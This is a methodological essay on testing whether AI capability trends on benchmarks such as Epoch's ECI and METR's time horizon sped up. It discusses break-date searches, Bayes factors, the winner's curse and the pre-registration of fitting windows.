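The frontier rule causes a subtler problem. If an early model scores several points too high by luck, the next few models do not beat it, so the record stays flat until real progress catches up, and then it climbs again. A chart of records shows this as a lull followed by an acceleration, although the underlying pace never changed. This could well have happened in Epoch's data, since the interval around GPT-4's score is 18 points wide, compared with 7 for Gemini 3 Pro.

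No table of cutoffs covers all of this, but a null simulation can. For data like Epoch's it would go as follows:

1. Fit one straight line to the real records. This line is the null hypothesis.
2. Give every model in the table, not only the record holders, an underlying score equal to the line at its release date minus a plausible gap. Part of each observed gap is measurement error, so shrink the gaps somewhat to avoid counting that error twice.
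3. Add a random error to each score. Take its size from the model's published interval, and let models share part of their error if they came out close together or took the same benchmarks.
4. Apply the frontier rule to the artificial scores. The number of records will vary from one data set to the next, as it should.
5. Run the complete search over the same range of dates, and store the largest F. If the real analysis also tried other measures or other rules for which models count, do that here too.
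6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least several thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.
7. Repeat everything with weaker and stronger links between errors, because the data do not determine this setting.

Most shortcuts go wrong at step 5. A simulation that tests only April 2024 in each artificial data set reproduces the p-value for a known date and does not correct for the search. Step 7 can change the conclusion, as it could have for Christiano, whose cutoff depended on which model of the economy he believed. It is also useful to run the procedure on artificial data with a kink built in, to see how often the test would find it.

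If the p-value stays below 5% under every reasonable setting, searching for the break date can't explain the kink. If it varies from 2% to 15% across those settings, the report should give that range.

### Shuffling the residuals

Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a death rate has started to fall faster. Kim, Fay and colleagues published a permutation test for it in 2000, and the US National Cancer Institute built it into its Joinpoint software. The analyst fits a straight line, shuffles its residuals at random among the dates, adds them back to the line and repeats the search for a bend. After a few thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled series with a bend at least as strong as the one in the real data.

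Shuffling the residuals avoids having to assume a bell curve, because the test uses the distribution of the actual residuals. It also accounts for the search automatically. But it assumes that any residual could have occurred at any date, which is reasonable for annual death rates based on large populations but not for Epoch's records. Shuffling would move the large errors of 2022 into 2025, where scores are far more precise, and would destroy any link between neighbouring errors.

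O'Reilly and Whelan handle uneven scatter with a wild bootstrap. In its simplest form, each residual stays at its own date and only its sign changes at random, so noisy periods stay noisy. This would suit the ECI better than shuffling the residuals.

Neither method enforces the frontier rule that a record can never fall. A line with rearranged residuals often falls, so many of the artificial series could not have been frontiers. The wild bootstrap is good enough for a quick check on a kink in record scores, but the full simulation is worth the extra work when people will base forecasts on the claim.

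### A break at the newest model

All of these searches leave out the last few points, so they can't show whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend in the week it appeared. Testing for that requires comparing new models with a line fitted only to the old ones.

Chow described a method for cases with too few new points to fit a second line. The analyst extends the old line and tests whether the new points miss it by more than expected from the past scatter around the line and the uncertainty of the extrapolation. With a single new point, this means checking whether the point falls outside a prediction interval.

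Claude Fable 5 is a fair test because it came out half a year after Epoch's December 2025 analysis and so played no part in the search for a break date. It scored 5.6 points above the extended single line. The 17 earlier records scatter around that line by about 4 points, and extrapolation raises the standard error of the forecast to 4.4. F is therefore about 1.6, well below the cutoff of 4.5. However, one model is weak evidence. The test is also insensitive because the large errors in early scores add to the scatter, even though recent scores are much more precise.

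Chow's version relies on normally distributed errors. In a separate 2003 paper, Donald Andrews proposed end-of-sample tests that work without that assumption, even when successive errors are correlated. With three new points, for example, the analyst measures how far they lie from the trend as a group, then does the same for every run of three consecutive points in the older data. The break is significant if the new group lies farther from the trend than nearly all of the earlier ones.

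This works well with a hundred older points but badly with eight, the number of frontier models Anthropic had before Mythos Preview. If there is no break and the errors are interchangeable, the newest of nine points will be the most extreme one time in nine, so even an enormous leap could not have produced a p-value below about 11%. One new model can reach the 5% level this way only if there are at least 19 older ones, and Epoch's 17 records fall just short. Testing three new models together is worse, because Anthropic's eight older ones provide only six overlapping groups of three for comparison.

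An analyst can get a smaller p-value by assuming a bell curve, but then the result depends on the shape of the tails, which eight data points are too few to show. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it, so it was reasonable to call the first gap unusual, but nobody could have attached a reliable probability to it in April 2026.

With only one new model, even a significant result could not have distinguished an outlier from a jump or a kink, because Chow's test and the end-of-sample tests both respond to any departure from the old line. Two or three new models can make an outlier unlikely, but telling a jump from a kink takes longer. Testing only after a striking release, or again after every release, also raises the false-alarm rate above the nominal rate.

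### How uncertain the date is

A search returns a single best date even when many others fit almost as well. According to Casini and Perron, only the observations close to a break help locate it, and the size of the change largely determines how precisely we can date it. Another three years of scores would therefore improve the estimate of the later slope much more than the estimate of the date.

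The usual confidence intervals for a break date are too short when the break is small. Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed an alternative in 2007. For each candidate date, they suppose that the break happened then and test whether any instability remains in the data. The confidence set contains every date that passes. A small break leaves little instability whichever date they try, so many dates pass and the set is appropriately wide.

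In the comparisons that Casini and Perron review, these sets come closest to the promised coverage, but they are long. With correlated errors, they can include the entire sample even when the break is very large. Other methods either give shorter intervals that miss the true date too often or are too cautious. Casini and Perron conclude that the field still needs a method with both good coverage and reasonable length.

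A simpler version of the idea is to move the kink in Epoch's records and measure how much worse the fit gets. This calculation is again rough, because it treats the errors as independent and of equal variance. Moving the kink from 8 April 2024 to 12 September, when o1-preview was released, raises the squared error by about 15%. The corresponding F is about 2, far below the cutoff of 4.7, so the data do not reject the later date. All dates from about July 2023 to January 2025 pass the same test. Epoch resampled the full set of models, found the records again each time, and obtained a 90% interval that ended in August 2024. The difference matters because Epoch's interval seemed to rule out reasoning models as the cause of the kink.

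Both ranges assume that there was exactly one change. To show what can go wrong when there are more, Doornik generated series of 100 points with two changes in slope, at points 33 and 66, and searched for only one. With two changes in slope, the best single date need not settle on either, however much data there is, whereas a search on a series with two jumps in level tends to find one of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both more than 5 points above Epoch's kinked line. If growth was fast, slowed after GPT-4 and then sped up again, April 2024 may be a compromise between those two changes rather than the date of either.

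A temporary disturbance can also look like a permanent break. *Is There a Trend Break in US GNP* reports simulations in which wars and depressions affect output only temporarily. In moderate-sized samples, Zivot and Andrews's test often classified these effects as breaks in the trend. The paper recommends the test only when there is no plausible economic explanation for the apparent break. The lull after GPT-4 could be a temporary effect, for instance if developers were between generations of large models.

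The date of a recent break is almost impossible to determine from one to three new models. Moving Anthropic's break from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shifts it by only about ten weeks but raises the slope ratio from 1.86 to 4.3. A valid confidence set for the break date would include both dates and probably several earlier ones, so the range of possible ratios would be very wide.

### Slopes that a search exaggerates

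Even if a kink passes every test, the estimated change in slope is likely to be too large. The search picks the date at which the data bend most, and chance errors that exaggerate the bend at a date make the search more likely to pick it. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

We can roughly estimate how much searching for a break date inflates the apparent change in slope in Epoch's data. If the trend were straight and scores scattered around it as they do now, a kink fitted at a fixed date in the middle of the period would typically show a change of about 2 points a year in either direction. A kink at the best date found by searching would typically show 3 to 4. Epoch's estimated change is about 7, so chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it, but the estimate should be adjusted down somewhat. The slope ratio of 1.85 is better read as a somewhat high estimate than as a central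 one.

Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey published a formal correction in 2021. Their method finds which true slopes would plausibly produce the observed estimate, given that this date won the search. It yields an estimate that is as likely to be too low as too high, and an interval that keeps its stated coverage despite the selection. The correction is small when the chosen date wins by a wide margin, because luck then had little effect on the choice. When several dates are nearly tied, as they are in Epoch's records, the correction can be large and the interval very wide. The theory relies on large samples, so with 17 points it would be worth checking the correction by simulation too.

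No correction of this kind can make the steepest of Anthropic's April slopes, 67.4 points a year, reliable, because it rests on only two scores. At best, the method could give an interval ranging from no change to an implausibly fast one.

A simpler protection is to find the break date in one set of data and estimate the slope in another. Splitting 17 points in half would leave too few for either job, but new releases can provide the second set. The winner's curse doesn't affect them, because their errors didn't influence the choice of date. For Epoch's kink, the 2026 records were the second set, and its accurate forecast for Claude Fable 5 suggests that the search had not badly exaggerated the later slope. Three new records spread over half a year are enough for a rough check like this one, but if all three came in the same month, errors of two or three points would hide the progress between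 them.

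## How does Bayesian reasoning treat a break date suggested by the data?

A Bayesian analyst doesn't raise the cutoff to allow for a search. Instead, the analyst compares two hypotheses, "no break" and "a break at some unknown date", and works out how probable the data are under each. The ratio of these probabilities is the Bayes factor, and it turns the odds of a break before seeing the data into the odds afterwards:

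posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

"A break at some unknown date" leaves open both the date τ and the change in slope c. The analyst therefore averages the likelihood over all their possible values, giving each value a weight equal to its prior probability:

P(data | break) = Σ P(τ) ∫ P(data | τ, c) P(c) dc

### Averaging over dates

Suppose that a break could have happened at any of ten dates, all equally likely. A break at one of them would make the data 50 times likelier than no break, and a break at any of the other nine would make no difference. The Bayes factor is

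(50 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 5.9

An analyst who keeps only the best date gets 50, which would be correct only if that date had been certain before anyone saw the data.

Listing more dates doesn't by itself increase the penalty. If the analyst divides each period into ten shorter ones, ten of the hundred dates now fit 50 times better, and the average is still 5.9. What matters is the share of the search range that fits well. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, derive the penalty for physicists who look for a particle of unknown mass. If the likelihood has one bell-shaped peak with standard deviation σ inside a range of length Δ, its average is the peak value divided by

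Δ / (√(2π) × σ)

This is roughly the number of places that an analyst can tell apart using the data. Frequentists make nearly the same correction by asking how large the best result would get by chance. Grosso and colleagues conclude that both approaches carry the penalty, and that its size depends on how widely the analyst defines the search.

### The size of the change

The prior on the change in slope is harder to choose. Suppose the date is known and the estimated change is 6 points a year, with a standard error of 2. This estimate is 90 times more likely if the true change is exactly 6 than if there is no change. The table shows the Bayes factor if the prior is a bell curve centred on zero.

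| Standard deviation of the prior (points a year) | Bayes factor for a break |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 18 |
| 20 | 8.6 |
| 60 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |

With the widest prior, the same estimate counts more than five to one against a break, although it is three standard errors from zero. Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. It arises because, under that prior, a break would usually change the slope by hundreds of points a year, so an estimate of 6 would be unlikely. The analyst may have chosen a wide prior to be open-minded, but it makes a real break harder to detect. A very narrow prior fails too, because it rules out changes as large as the one in the data.

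To avoid such a penalty for the strength of a signal, Bayer and Seljak (2020) set the prior's width to the observed strength in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*. Grosso and colleagues note that a strict Bayesian could object to a prior that depends on the result. The objection is strong in this example, because a width of about 6 gives nearly the largest factor that any bell curve centred on zero can give.

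For AI trends, past rates roughly indicate a sensible width. The frontier has gained about 5 to 20 ECI points a year, so changes of a few points are plausible and changes of hundreds are not. Any width from 3 to 15 gives a factor between 11 and 18, so the conclusion is fairly stable within that range.

### What Epoch's factor of 5.7 implies

Epoch AI calculated its Bayes factor of 5.7 for the April 2024 kink from BIC, without averaging over possible dates. Half the difference between two models' BIC values approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor. With the best-fitting date and slopes, the kinked line makes the 17 record scores about 98 times as likely as the straight line does. The kinked line has two extra parameters, the date and the change in slope. BIC in effect divides the 98 by √17 for each, which gives about 5.7.

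Someone who gave a kink a 30% chance beforehand had prior odds of 0.43. Multiplying by the Bayes factor of 5.7 gives posterior odds of 2.4, or a probability of 71%. Prior probabilities of 10% and 50% become 39% and 85%. The evidence should make all three people more confident that there was a kink, but the person who started at 10% would still think there probably wasn't one.

BIC's usual derivation is doubtful for break dates because it assumes that the likelihood is smooth near its peak and narrows steadily as data accumulate. The likelihood curve has a corner at each model's release date, where moving the candidate break date past the release shifts that model from one trend line to the other. If there is no break, the candidate date has no effect on the data, so more data need not narrow the curve. Zhang and Siegmund (2007), in *A modified Bayes information criterion*, report that such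 irregularities make BIC work poorly for choosing the number of breaks, and derive a replacement.

The replacements usually penalize breaks more heavily. *A Selective Review on Information Criteria in Multiple Change Point Detection* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas for data that jump between constant levels with known scatter. The standard penalty for one more jump is 2 ln n. Zhang and Siegmund's is 3 ln n plus a term for the position of the jumps, which lowers the total somewhat. That formula doesn't carry over directly to Epoch's joined lines, because a kink changes the fit more gradually than a jump does. Kim and Kim (2015), in *Consistent model selection in segmented line regression*, also proposed a harsher penalty for joined lines, after other researchers found that BIC tended to report too many breaks.

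With only 17 points, the averaging is easy to do directly. The figures below come from a rough refit of Epoch's table, not from Epoch. They assume independent errors of equal size and the same prior probability for every date in Epoch's search range.

| Calculation | Bayes factor for a kink |
|---|---|
| Best date and best slopes, no penalty | 98 |
| BIC | 5.7 |
| Average over dates, with BIC's penalty for the change in slope | 4.6 |
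| Average over dates, changes in slope and amounts of scatter | 2.3 |

Averaging over dates divides the likelihood ratio by about 5, compared with 4.1 under BIC, so BIC's penalty for the date was only slightly too small here. The larger reduction comes in the last row, where the prior on the change in slope is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of about 9 points a year for a break in April 2024. BIC is an approximation for large samples, and there are only 17 data points here. A Bayes factor of 2.3 raises prior probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% to only 20%, 50% and 70%.

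The same calculation gives a probability for each date, assuming there was one kink. About half the probability falls between mid-February and early September 2024, and 90% falls between late March 2023 and early January 2025. The chance that the kink came after o1-preview is about 14%.

The Bayes factor depends on the prior for the date. An analyst who was certain that any change would start with o1-preview on 12 September 2024 would get a factor of 3.9. One who gave that date half the prior probability and spread the rest evenly would get 3.1. Both priors are legitimate if the reasons for them don't come from the scores. Putting all the prior probability on 8 April would give a factor of 10, but nobody had a reason to choose that date before fitting the curve.

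These comparisons also leave out other shapes. The quadratic curve did only a little worse than the kink on BIC. If the straight line, the kink and the quadratic start out equally likely, BIC gives the kink a probability of about 62%, the quadratic 27% and the straight line 11%. Including the quadratic therefore lowers the probability of a sudden change from the 85% above to about 62%, but raises the probability of some kind of acceleration to about 89%. There may also have been several breaks. *A Bayesian Joinpoint regression model with an unknown number of break-points* (2011) criticises choosing one number of breaks when others are almost as likely, and carries that uncertainty into the results.

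### When the reason for looking matters

According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that data provide about competing hypotheses is in the hypotheses' likelihoods. Suppose a coin lands tails three times in twelve tosses. If the experimenter planned to toss it twelve times, the p-value for a bias towards heads is 7.3%. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the p-value is 3.3%. But the ratio of the likelihoods of any two possible biases is the same under both plans, so anyone who accepts the principle draws the same conclusion from both. On this view, the evidence for a break is the same whether or not a striking model release prompted the analyst to look for one.

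Error statisticians reject the principle because they judge evidence by how often the whole procedure would mislead, which depends on what the analyst would have done with other data. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates her position with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, so picking them out afterwards did not test them severely.

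Mayo accepts some hypotheses built from the data. If we compute a class's average test score from its list of scores, the result is bound to fit the list, but it would hardly fit if it were false. By her standard, the steepest of Anthropic's April slopes fails, because a line would have fitted its two scores whether or not the trend was real. A kink does much better if it survives a test that adjusts for the search for a break date.

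The Bayesian case for ignoring the trigger can be written out. Let "look" stand for the analyst's decision to investigate. Then

P(data, look | break) / P(data, look | no break) = Bayes factor × P(look | data, break) / P(look | data, no break)

If the analyst decides only on the basis of scores already in the data, the last ratio is 1 and the trigger drops out of the calculation. For example, an analyst may start work because Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend. If the statistical model includes every release and the full series, the likelihood already accounts for that high score and the ordinary scores before it, so counting the surprise again as a reason for suspicion would be a mistake.

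Error statisticians can also take some comfort from a mathematical guarantee. If there is no break, the probability that the Bayes factor in favor of one ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. For a factor of 5.7, the bound is a weaker 18%. These bounds hold if the analyst fixes the priors in advance and the no-break hypothesis gives a definite probability for every possible data set. Grosso and colleagues discuss related methods for experiments in which researchers monitor the data as they arrive.

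The trigger does matter if the series was picked from many. Suppose the claim is that AI progress as a whole sped up, and someone shows us one measure with a Bayes factor of 5.7. Three unseen measures have factors of 0.5 each. If the measures' errors are independent and the claim implies a speed-up on all four, the combined factor is 5.7 × 0.5³, or about 0.7, which is weak evidence against the claim. Leaving out the other three measures would turn this into moderate evidence for it. If the claim is only that some measure sped up, the analyst has to average over which one it was, just as with dates.

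Selection can also happen within a series. The frontier rule drops most models, and companies may not release models that disappoint them. A likelihood that treats the remaining scores as an ordinary sample does not account for this selection.

The argument also fails if the analyst sets the prior after the surprise. In the earlier example, with an estimated change of 6 points a year, a prior with a width of 6 gave a factor of 18. An analyst who sees the steep line and decides that only speed-ups were ever plausible gets 36. One who centres the prior on 6, with a standard deviation of 2, gets 64. All three apply the formula correctly, but the last two use the data twice. Choosing a prior this way is another of the forking paths, and it is easy to do because a change seems more plausible once it has appeared on a chart.

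### Does a prediction count for more?

Many people trust a theory more if it predicted a result than if someone built it to fit the result. Philosophers call the second case accommodation, and they disagree about whether people should trust such a theory less.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference between prediction and accommodation to overfitting. Someone who has seen the data can fit its noise as well as the trend, which is impossible for someone who hasn't. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. If we know both theories and can compare their AIC scores, which balance fit against simplicity, knowing who predicted the data adds nothing. If we can't, a successful prediction is indirect evidence that the theorist did not overfit.

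Epoch published its scores and method, so others can refit the trend lines and check how flexible they are. Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic's AECI, which relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so they have more reason to wait and see whether its trend line predicts later models.

In 2003, Roger White gave another argument, comparing a theorist to an archer whose aim at the truth may be good or bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a correct prediction is evidence of good aim, while a theory designed to fit the data would have fitted them either way. White thinks this holds even for an observer who knows all the evidence, because nobody can fully see how reliable a scientist's methods and judgement are. By this reasoning, a forecaster who in 2022 predicted the 2024 speed-up deserves more trust about 2028 than one who added the break to the trend in 2025.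 But if a hundred forecasters had each named a different month, one of them would have been right by luck, so we also need to know how many forecasters made predictions.

The objection is that timing alone can't change how well data support a theory. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a theory in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason, not the timing, gives the theory its extra weight. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters.

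The philosopher Colin Howson's argument about prior probabilities applies well to break dates. Suppose that one theory implies a break at exactly the date that fits 50 times better, while another allows a break at any of ten dates. If both start out equally probable, the data raise the odds of the first by a factor of 50 and of the second by only 5.9. Filling in the right date afterwards doesn't help the second theory, because the version with that date had only a tenth of the theory's prior probability. The first theory gains more because it allows fewer outcomes, and this would still be true if both theories had been written down after the data were seen. Averaging the likelihood over the possible dates already includes this penalty for accommodation.

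New data enter the calculation in the same way. In a rough calculation, Claude Fable 5's June 2026 score was about 2.5 times as probable under the kinked line as under the straight one, with both lines fitted to the records up to December 2025. This raises the averaged Bayes factor from 2.3 to about 6. An analyst who waited until June and put all the scores into one calculation with the same priors would get the same result.

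However, that analyst would have found it harder to keep the priors the same. By June, unlike in December, the later scores were public and could have influenced the choice of priors, measures and competing curves. Keynes and Howson are right that the date of an analysis adds no evidence when we can see every assumption and the reasons for it. We can rarely see all of that for a published trend line, so the date helps show which assumptions the surprise could not have influenced.

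## How can a fitting window be fixed in advance?

An analyst who publishes the fitting window before a surprising model comes out can show that the model did not influence the choice. In pre-registration, the analyst does this for the whole analysis, writing down every step and depositing the document in a public archive that dates it and keeps all later versions. The analyst's choices then can't depend on the data, so the p-value has its usual meaning.

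A registration need not contain the best possible analysis, but it has to be specific enough that two people working independently with the same scores would get the same slope. "We will test whether progress has sped up since 2024" is too vague because it doesn't specify the measure, the models or the test.

### What to write down

Each item in the table removes a choice that an analyst could otherwise make after seeing the scores.

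| Item | What an analyst could do if the registration left it open |
|---|---|
| Metric and version | Switch to the 80% horizon, the ECI or an older task suite if it shows a steeper line |
| Which models count | Drop a disappointing model, or add an unreleased one that scored well |
| Release dates | Use the announcement for one model and the end of training for another |
| Window | Start at the lowest recent point |
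| Candidate curves | Add a curve that happens to bend where the data do |
| Test and threshold | Lower the bar until the result clears it |
| Date of analysis | Run the test the day after a striking release |
| Revised scores | Keep the old score for one model and take the new score for another |
| Deviations | Present a late change as part of the original plan |

The date of analysis can also be fixed in advance, though this is easy to overlook. An analyst who refits the trend only after surprising releases will overestimate the pace on average. Fixing the date prevents this, because the analyst can't refit early in response to a striking release.

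Setting a threshold in advance matters most when a result falls just short of it. An analyst who finds a slope ratio of 1.95, as Ho and colleagues did for April 2024, will be tempted to call it a doubling unless a threshold of 2 is already on record. Choosing the method for comparing curves in advance matters for the same reason, which is why Epoch decided beforehand that its main test would be forecasts up to six months ahead.

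The registration also has to be public from the start. Otherwise an analyst could file ten plans with ten different windows and later show only the one that worked.

### Why the version of the metric matters

METR's new task suite in January 2026 changed the trend even though the models stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and switched to different evaluation software. It had good reason to, since some of the old tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on. But the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. This increased the gap between the two models from 4.0 doublings to 5.9, which shortened the doubling time between them from 159 days to 109.

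Someone who had registered "METR's 50% time horizon since 2023" without naming a version could therefore have reported a doubling time of either 165 or 131 days in February 2026. METR considers the new suite an improvement but acknowledges choosing the tasks without rigid criteria, so the two suites measure slightly different things. The set of models also changed, as METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 and the number of record-setting models fell from 17 to 11. The safest course is to name the version and file a copy of the scores with the registration.

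A trend can change even when the ranking of models stays the same, because the trend depends on the distances between their scores. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast the price of using AI models falls after adjusting for their quality, measured with an index built from 64 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks that link older and newer models showed signs that some models might have seen the questions in training. Leaving out these six hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated price fall from 59% a year to 32%, or from 40% to 29% after allowing for uncertainty in the quality scores.

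### Four rules for the window

A registration can set the window by a fixed start date, a fixed length, a fixed number of recent records, or an event. The table compares these options under the assumptions of the earlier examples, in which a new record comes every three months, scores scatter around the trend by half a doubling, and the doubling time is six months. The doubling time then falls to three months, and the analyst fits the trend a year later, after four records at the new pace.

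| Window rule | Average fitted doubling time (true value: 3 months) | Typical range if the pace had stayed at 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, with 12 records from before the change | 5.0 months | 5.7 to 6.3 months |
| Last two years | 3.8 months | 5.2 to 7.1 months |
| Last six records | 3.2 months | 4.8 to 7.9 months |
| Start at an event that coincides with the change | 3.0 months | 4.1 to 10.9 months |

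The typical range covers about two thirds of cases. Rules that detect a change quickly give much less precise estimates when nothing has changed.

A fixed start date gives the most stable estimate, but it is slow to show recent changes and gets slower each year as old data accumulate. A fixed-length window avoids this by dropping old models, but the slope can then change on a day when no model comes out, because an old one has left the window. The window may also hold too few points. On the ECI, no model set a record for almost a year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a nine-month window ending in January 2024 would have been empty.

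A window of the last six records always contains six points, but they may span too little time. If developers release several strong models within weeks of each other, the new records can push a year of older data out of the window, and small errors in the new scores then have a large effect on the slope.

A window that starts at an event works well if the event changed the pace of progress, but it misses changes that have other causes. It also gives no usable estimate until several more models have come out. The definition of the event has to be precise enough to give a single date. "The first reasoning model", for example, could mean o1-preview in September 2024 or the full o1 in December.

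To test whether the pace has changed, it is usually best to fix the start date and allow a change in slope at a date named in advance, because this uses all the older data as a baseline. To estimate the current pace, an analyst can use a combined rule such as "the last two years or the last eight records, whichever is longer", which avoids both empty and very short windows. An analyst can also register an average over several windows.

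### A registration for a time-horizon trend

An analyst who wants to test for a new speed-up could file something like this on 15 December 2026:

1. Test whether METR's 50% time horizon grows faster in 2027 than it did from January 2024 to December 2026.
2. Use METR's point estimates on its current task suite, including the longer tasks it added in November 2026. A copy of today's estimates accompanies this plan.
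3. Count every model, from any developer, that beat all earlier estimates when it came out. Leave out models that nobody outside the company can use.
4. Date each model by the first day on which anyone outside the company could use it.
5. Fit log₂(horizon) against the date, starting on 1 January 2024, with a kink on 1 January 2027. Also fit a straight line, a quadratic curve and a line with a jump on the same day, and report all four fits.
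6. Test for an increase in slope at the 5% level. Take the cutoff from the simulation code filed with this plan, which applies the frontier rule to artificial data without a kink.
7. Run the analysis once, on 31 January 2028, with models released by the end of 2027. If fewer than four of the new models set records, wait until 31 July 2028 and include models released by the end of June.
8. Use the estimates that METR lists on the day of the analysis, then repeat the test with the first estimate METR published for each model. If METR gives only a lower limit for a model, enter that limit.
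9. If METR replaces the task suite, stay with the old one for as long as METR publishes results on it. After that, switch to the new suite only if METR has remeasured at least ten of the older record-setting models. Otherwise, end the test without a result.
10. Log every change to this plan with its date and reason. State whether the analyst had already seen the new scores, and report the result with and without the change.

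The plan tests only for an increase, which is legitimate because the analyst chose to do so before seeing the data. Entering lower limits makes a speed-up harder to find, which is a real drawback because the best models had already reached the limit of METR's earlier tasks by April 2026. The rule for postponing the analysis depends on how many records appear, so the simulation in step 6 has to include that rule too.

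A positive result would show that growth in 2027 was faster than the average for the previous three years. The change might still have begun before 2027, since the test could also come out positive if growth had already sped up in late 2025.

### Only later models can test a claim

Nobody can now preregister a proper test of whether progress sped up in 2024, because the scores are public and analysts already know that the trend line bends that year. They can still write down a plan, but what they know will influence it.

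Zhu fixed the dataset first, then filed the registration before estimating anything, so the plan could not be adjusted to fit the estimates. This gives less protection than filing before the data exist, because the prices were public and anyone who followed the market knew roughly how they had moved.

Analysts of capability trends can turn a claim about the past into a prediction. For example, METR's fitted doubling time was about 188 days over the whole period and about 129 days since 2023. If both trends continue from the same level, the horizon will double 1.9 times in the next year at the slower rate and 2.8 times at the faster one. The difference, 0.9 doublings, is less than twice the scatter assumed above, so one model released a year from now could not distinguish the two trends. After two years the difference is 1.8 doublings, and a few models should be enough.

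### Testing after every new model

Many people will want to run the test whenever a new model comes out rather than wait until 2028, but the usual cutoffs aren't designed for repeated testing. Suppose an analyst adds up the errors of a correct forecast and, after each new model, tests at the 5% level whether the total is unusually large. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five models, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that an analyst who keeps testing this way will, with probability one, eventually find a break that doesn't exist.

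They proposed two monitoring procedures that keep the overall false-alarm rate at a chosen level. In the fluctuation procedure, the analyst re-estimates the trend with each new point and raises an alarm if it moves too far from the original estimate. In the CUSUM procedure (short for "cumulative sum"), the analyst forecasts each new point from all earlier ones, divides the error by its expected size and adds it to a running total. In its usual form, the alarm goes off when the size of the total exceeds

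√((m + k) × (ln((m + k)/m) + 2 ln(1/α)))

Here m is the number of older points, k is the number of new ones, and α is the accepted chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. With 12 older points and α at 5%, the boundary is 8.9 after one new model, 10.0 after four and 11.4 after eight. A single test at a date fixed in advance would need a total of only 2.0, 3.9 or 5.5, respectively. The boundary is higher because it allows an analyst to look at any time. The formula is an approximation for large samples, so with 12 points an analyst should check it by simulation.

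In practice, a single model will never set off this alarm. If the pace doubled in the example above, the running total would typically cross the boundary at the sixth new record, a year and a half after the change. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the delay depends on the size and timing of the change and on the amount of noise.

Monitoring also needs a baseline, which *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions* (Knorre, Wagner and Grupe, 2020) describes as a calibration period that the analyst knows, or at least assumes, to be free of breaks. This assumption is debatable for AI progress. A baseline starting in 2023 may contain the 2024 change, while one starting in late 2024 has few points and may contain a change in 2025.

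Anytime-valid tests also let analysts check results continuously. They work like a series of fair bets against the claim that the old trend still holds. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and, before each new model, bets on where it will score. If the old trend still holds, the bets make no money on average, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A Bayes factor with priors fixed in advance is one such series of bets, so the same limit applies to it.

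Suppose that the old trend is known exactly and the analyst registers a bet that the pace will double. If it does, the first three new records should be 0.5, 1 and 1.5 doublings above the old line. If the models score exactly that, the stake grows to 1.6, then 12, then over 1,000, so the alarm goes off at the third model. If the first model is instead a full doubling above the line and the next falls back to it, the stake rises to 4.5 and then drops to 0.6, which is the right response to an outlier. A lasting jump of one doubling would also set off the alarm, at the second model.

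### How soon a test could detect a speed-up

A single test on a fixed date is more sensitive than continuous monitoring, but it still needs several new models. The table gives the approximate chance that a test at the 5% level detects a faster pace, assuming 12 older records and the same scatter as before. The smaller speed-up, 1.4, is the one METR found when it added other companies' models to Anthropic's.

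| New records | Time since the change | Chance of detection if the pace doubles | Chance of detection if it rises 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 months | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 1 year | 95% | 35% |
| 6 | 18 months | Nearly 100% | 60% |
| 8 | 2 years | Nearly 100% | 80% |

With four new records, the model registration would probably detect a doubling of the pace, but it would miss a 1.4-fold increase about two-thirds of the time, so a negative result would be weak evidence that the pace hadn't changed. These figures assume independent errors and omit the effects of the frontier rule, which the simulation filed with the plan would include.

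Ho and colleagues detected a speed-up much faster in a simulation. They created artificial models whose capability growth suddenly doubled and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily, then generated the models' scores. From those scores alone, they estimated each model's capability, fitted two joined lines to the frontier models and searched for the best break date. They counted a speed-up as detected when the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. If every model sped up and the noise was at their baseline level, they detected the change within two to three months.

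Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Unexpectedly, the size of the speed-up mattered little.

The method was quick partly because it allowed many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested it on artificial data with no speed-up, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of observation. Even if the method caught every real speed-up, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when there was a speed-up as when there wasn't. Someone who had given a speed-up a 10% chance would then raise that to about 23% after an alarm.

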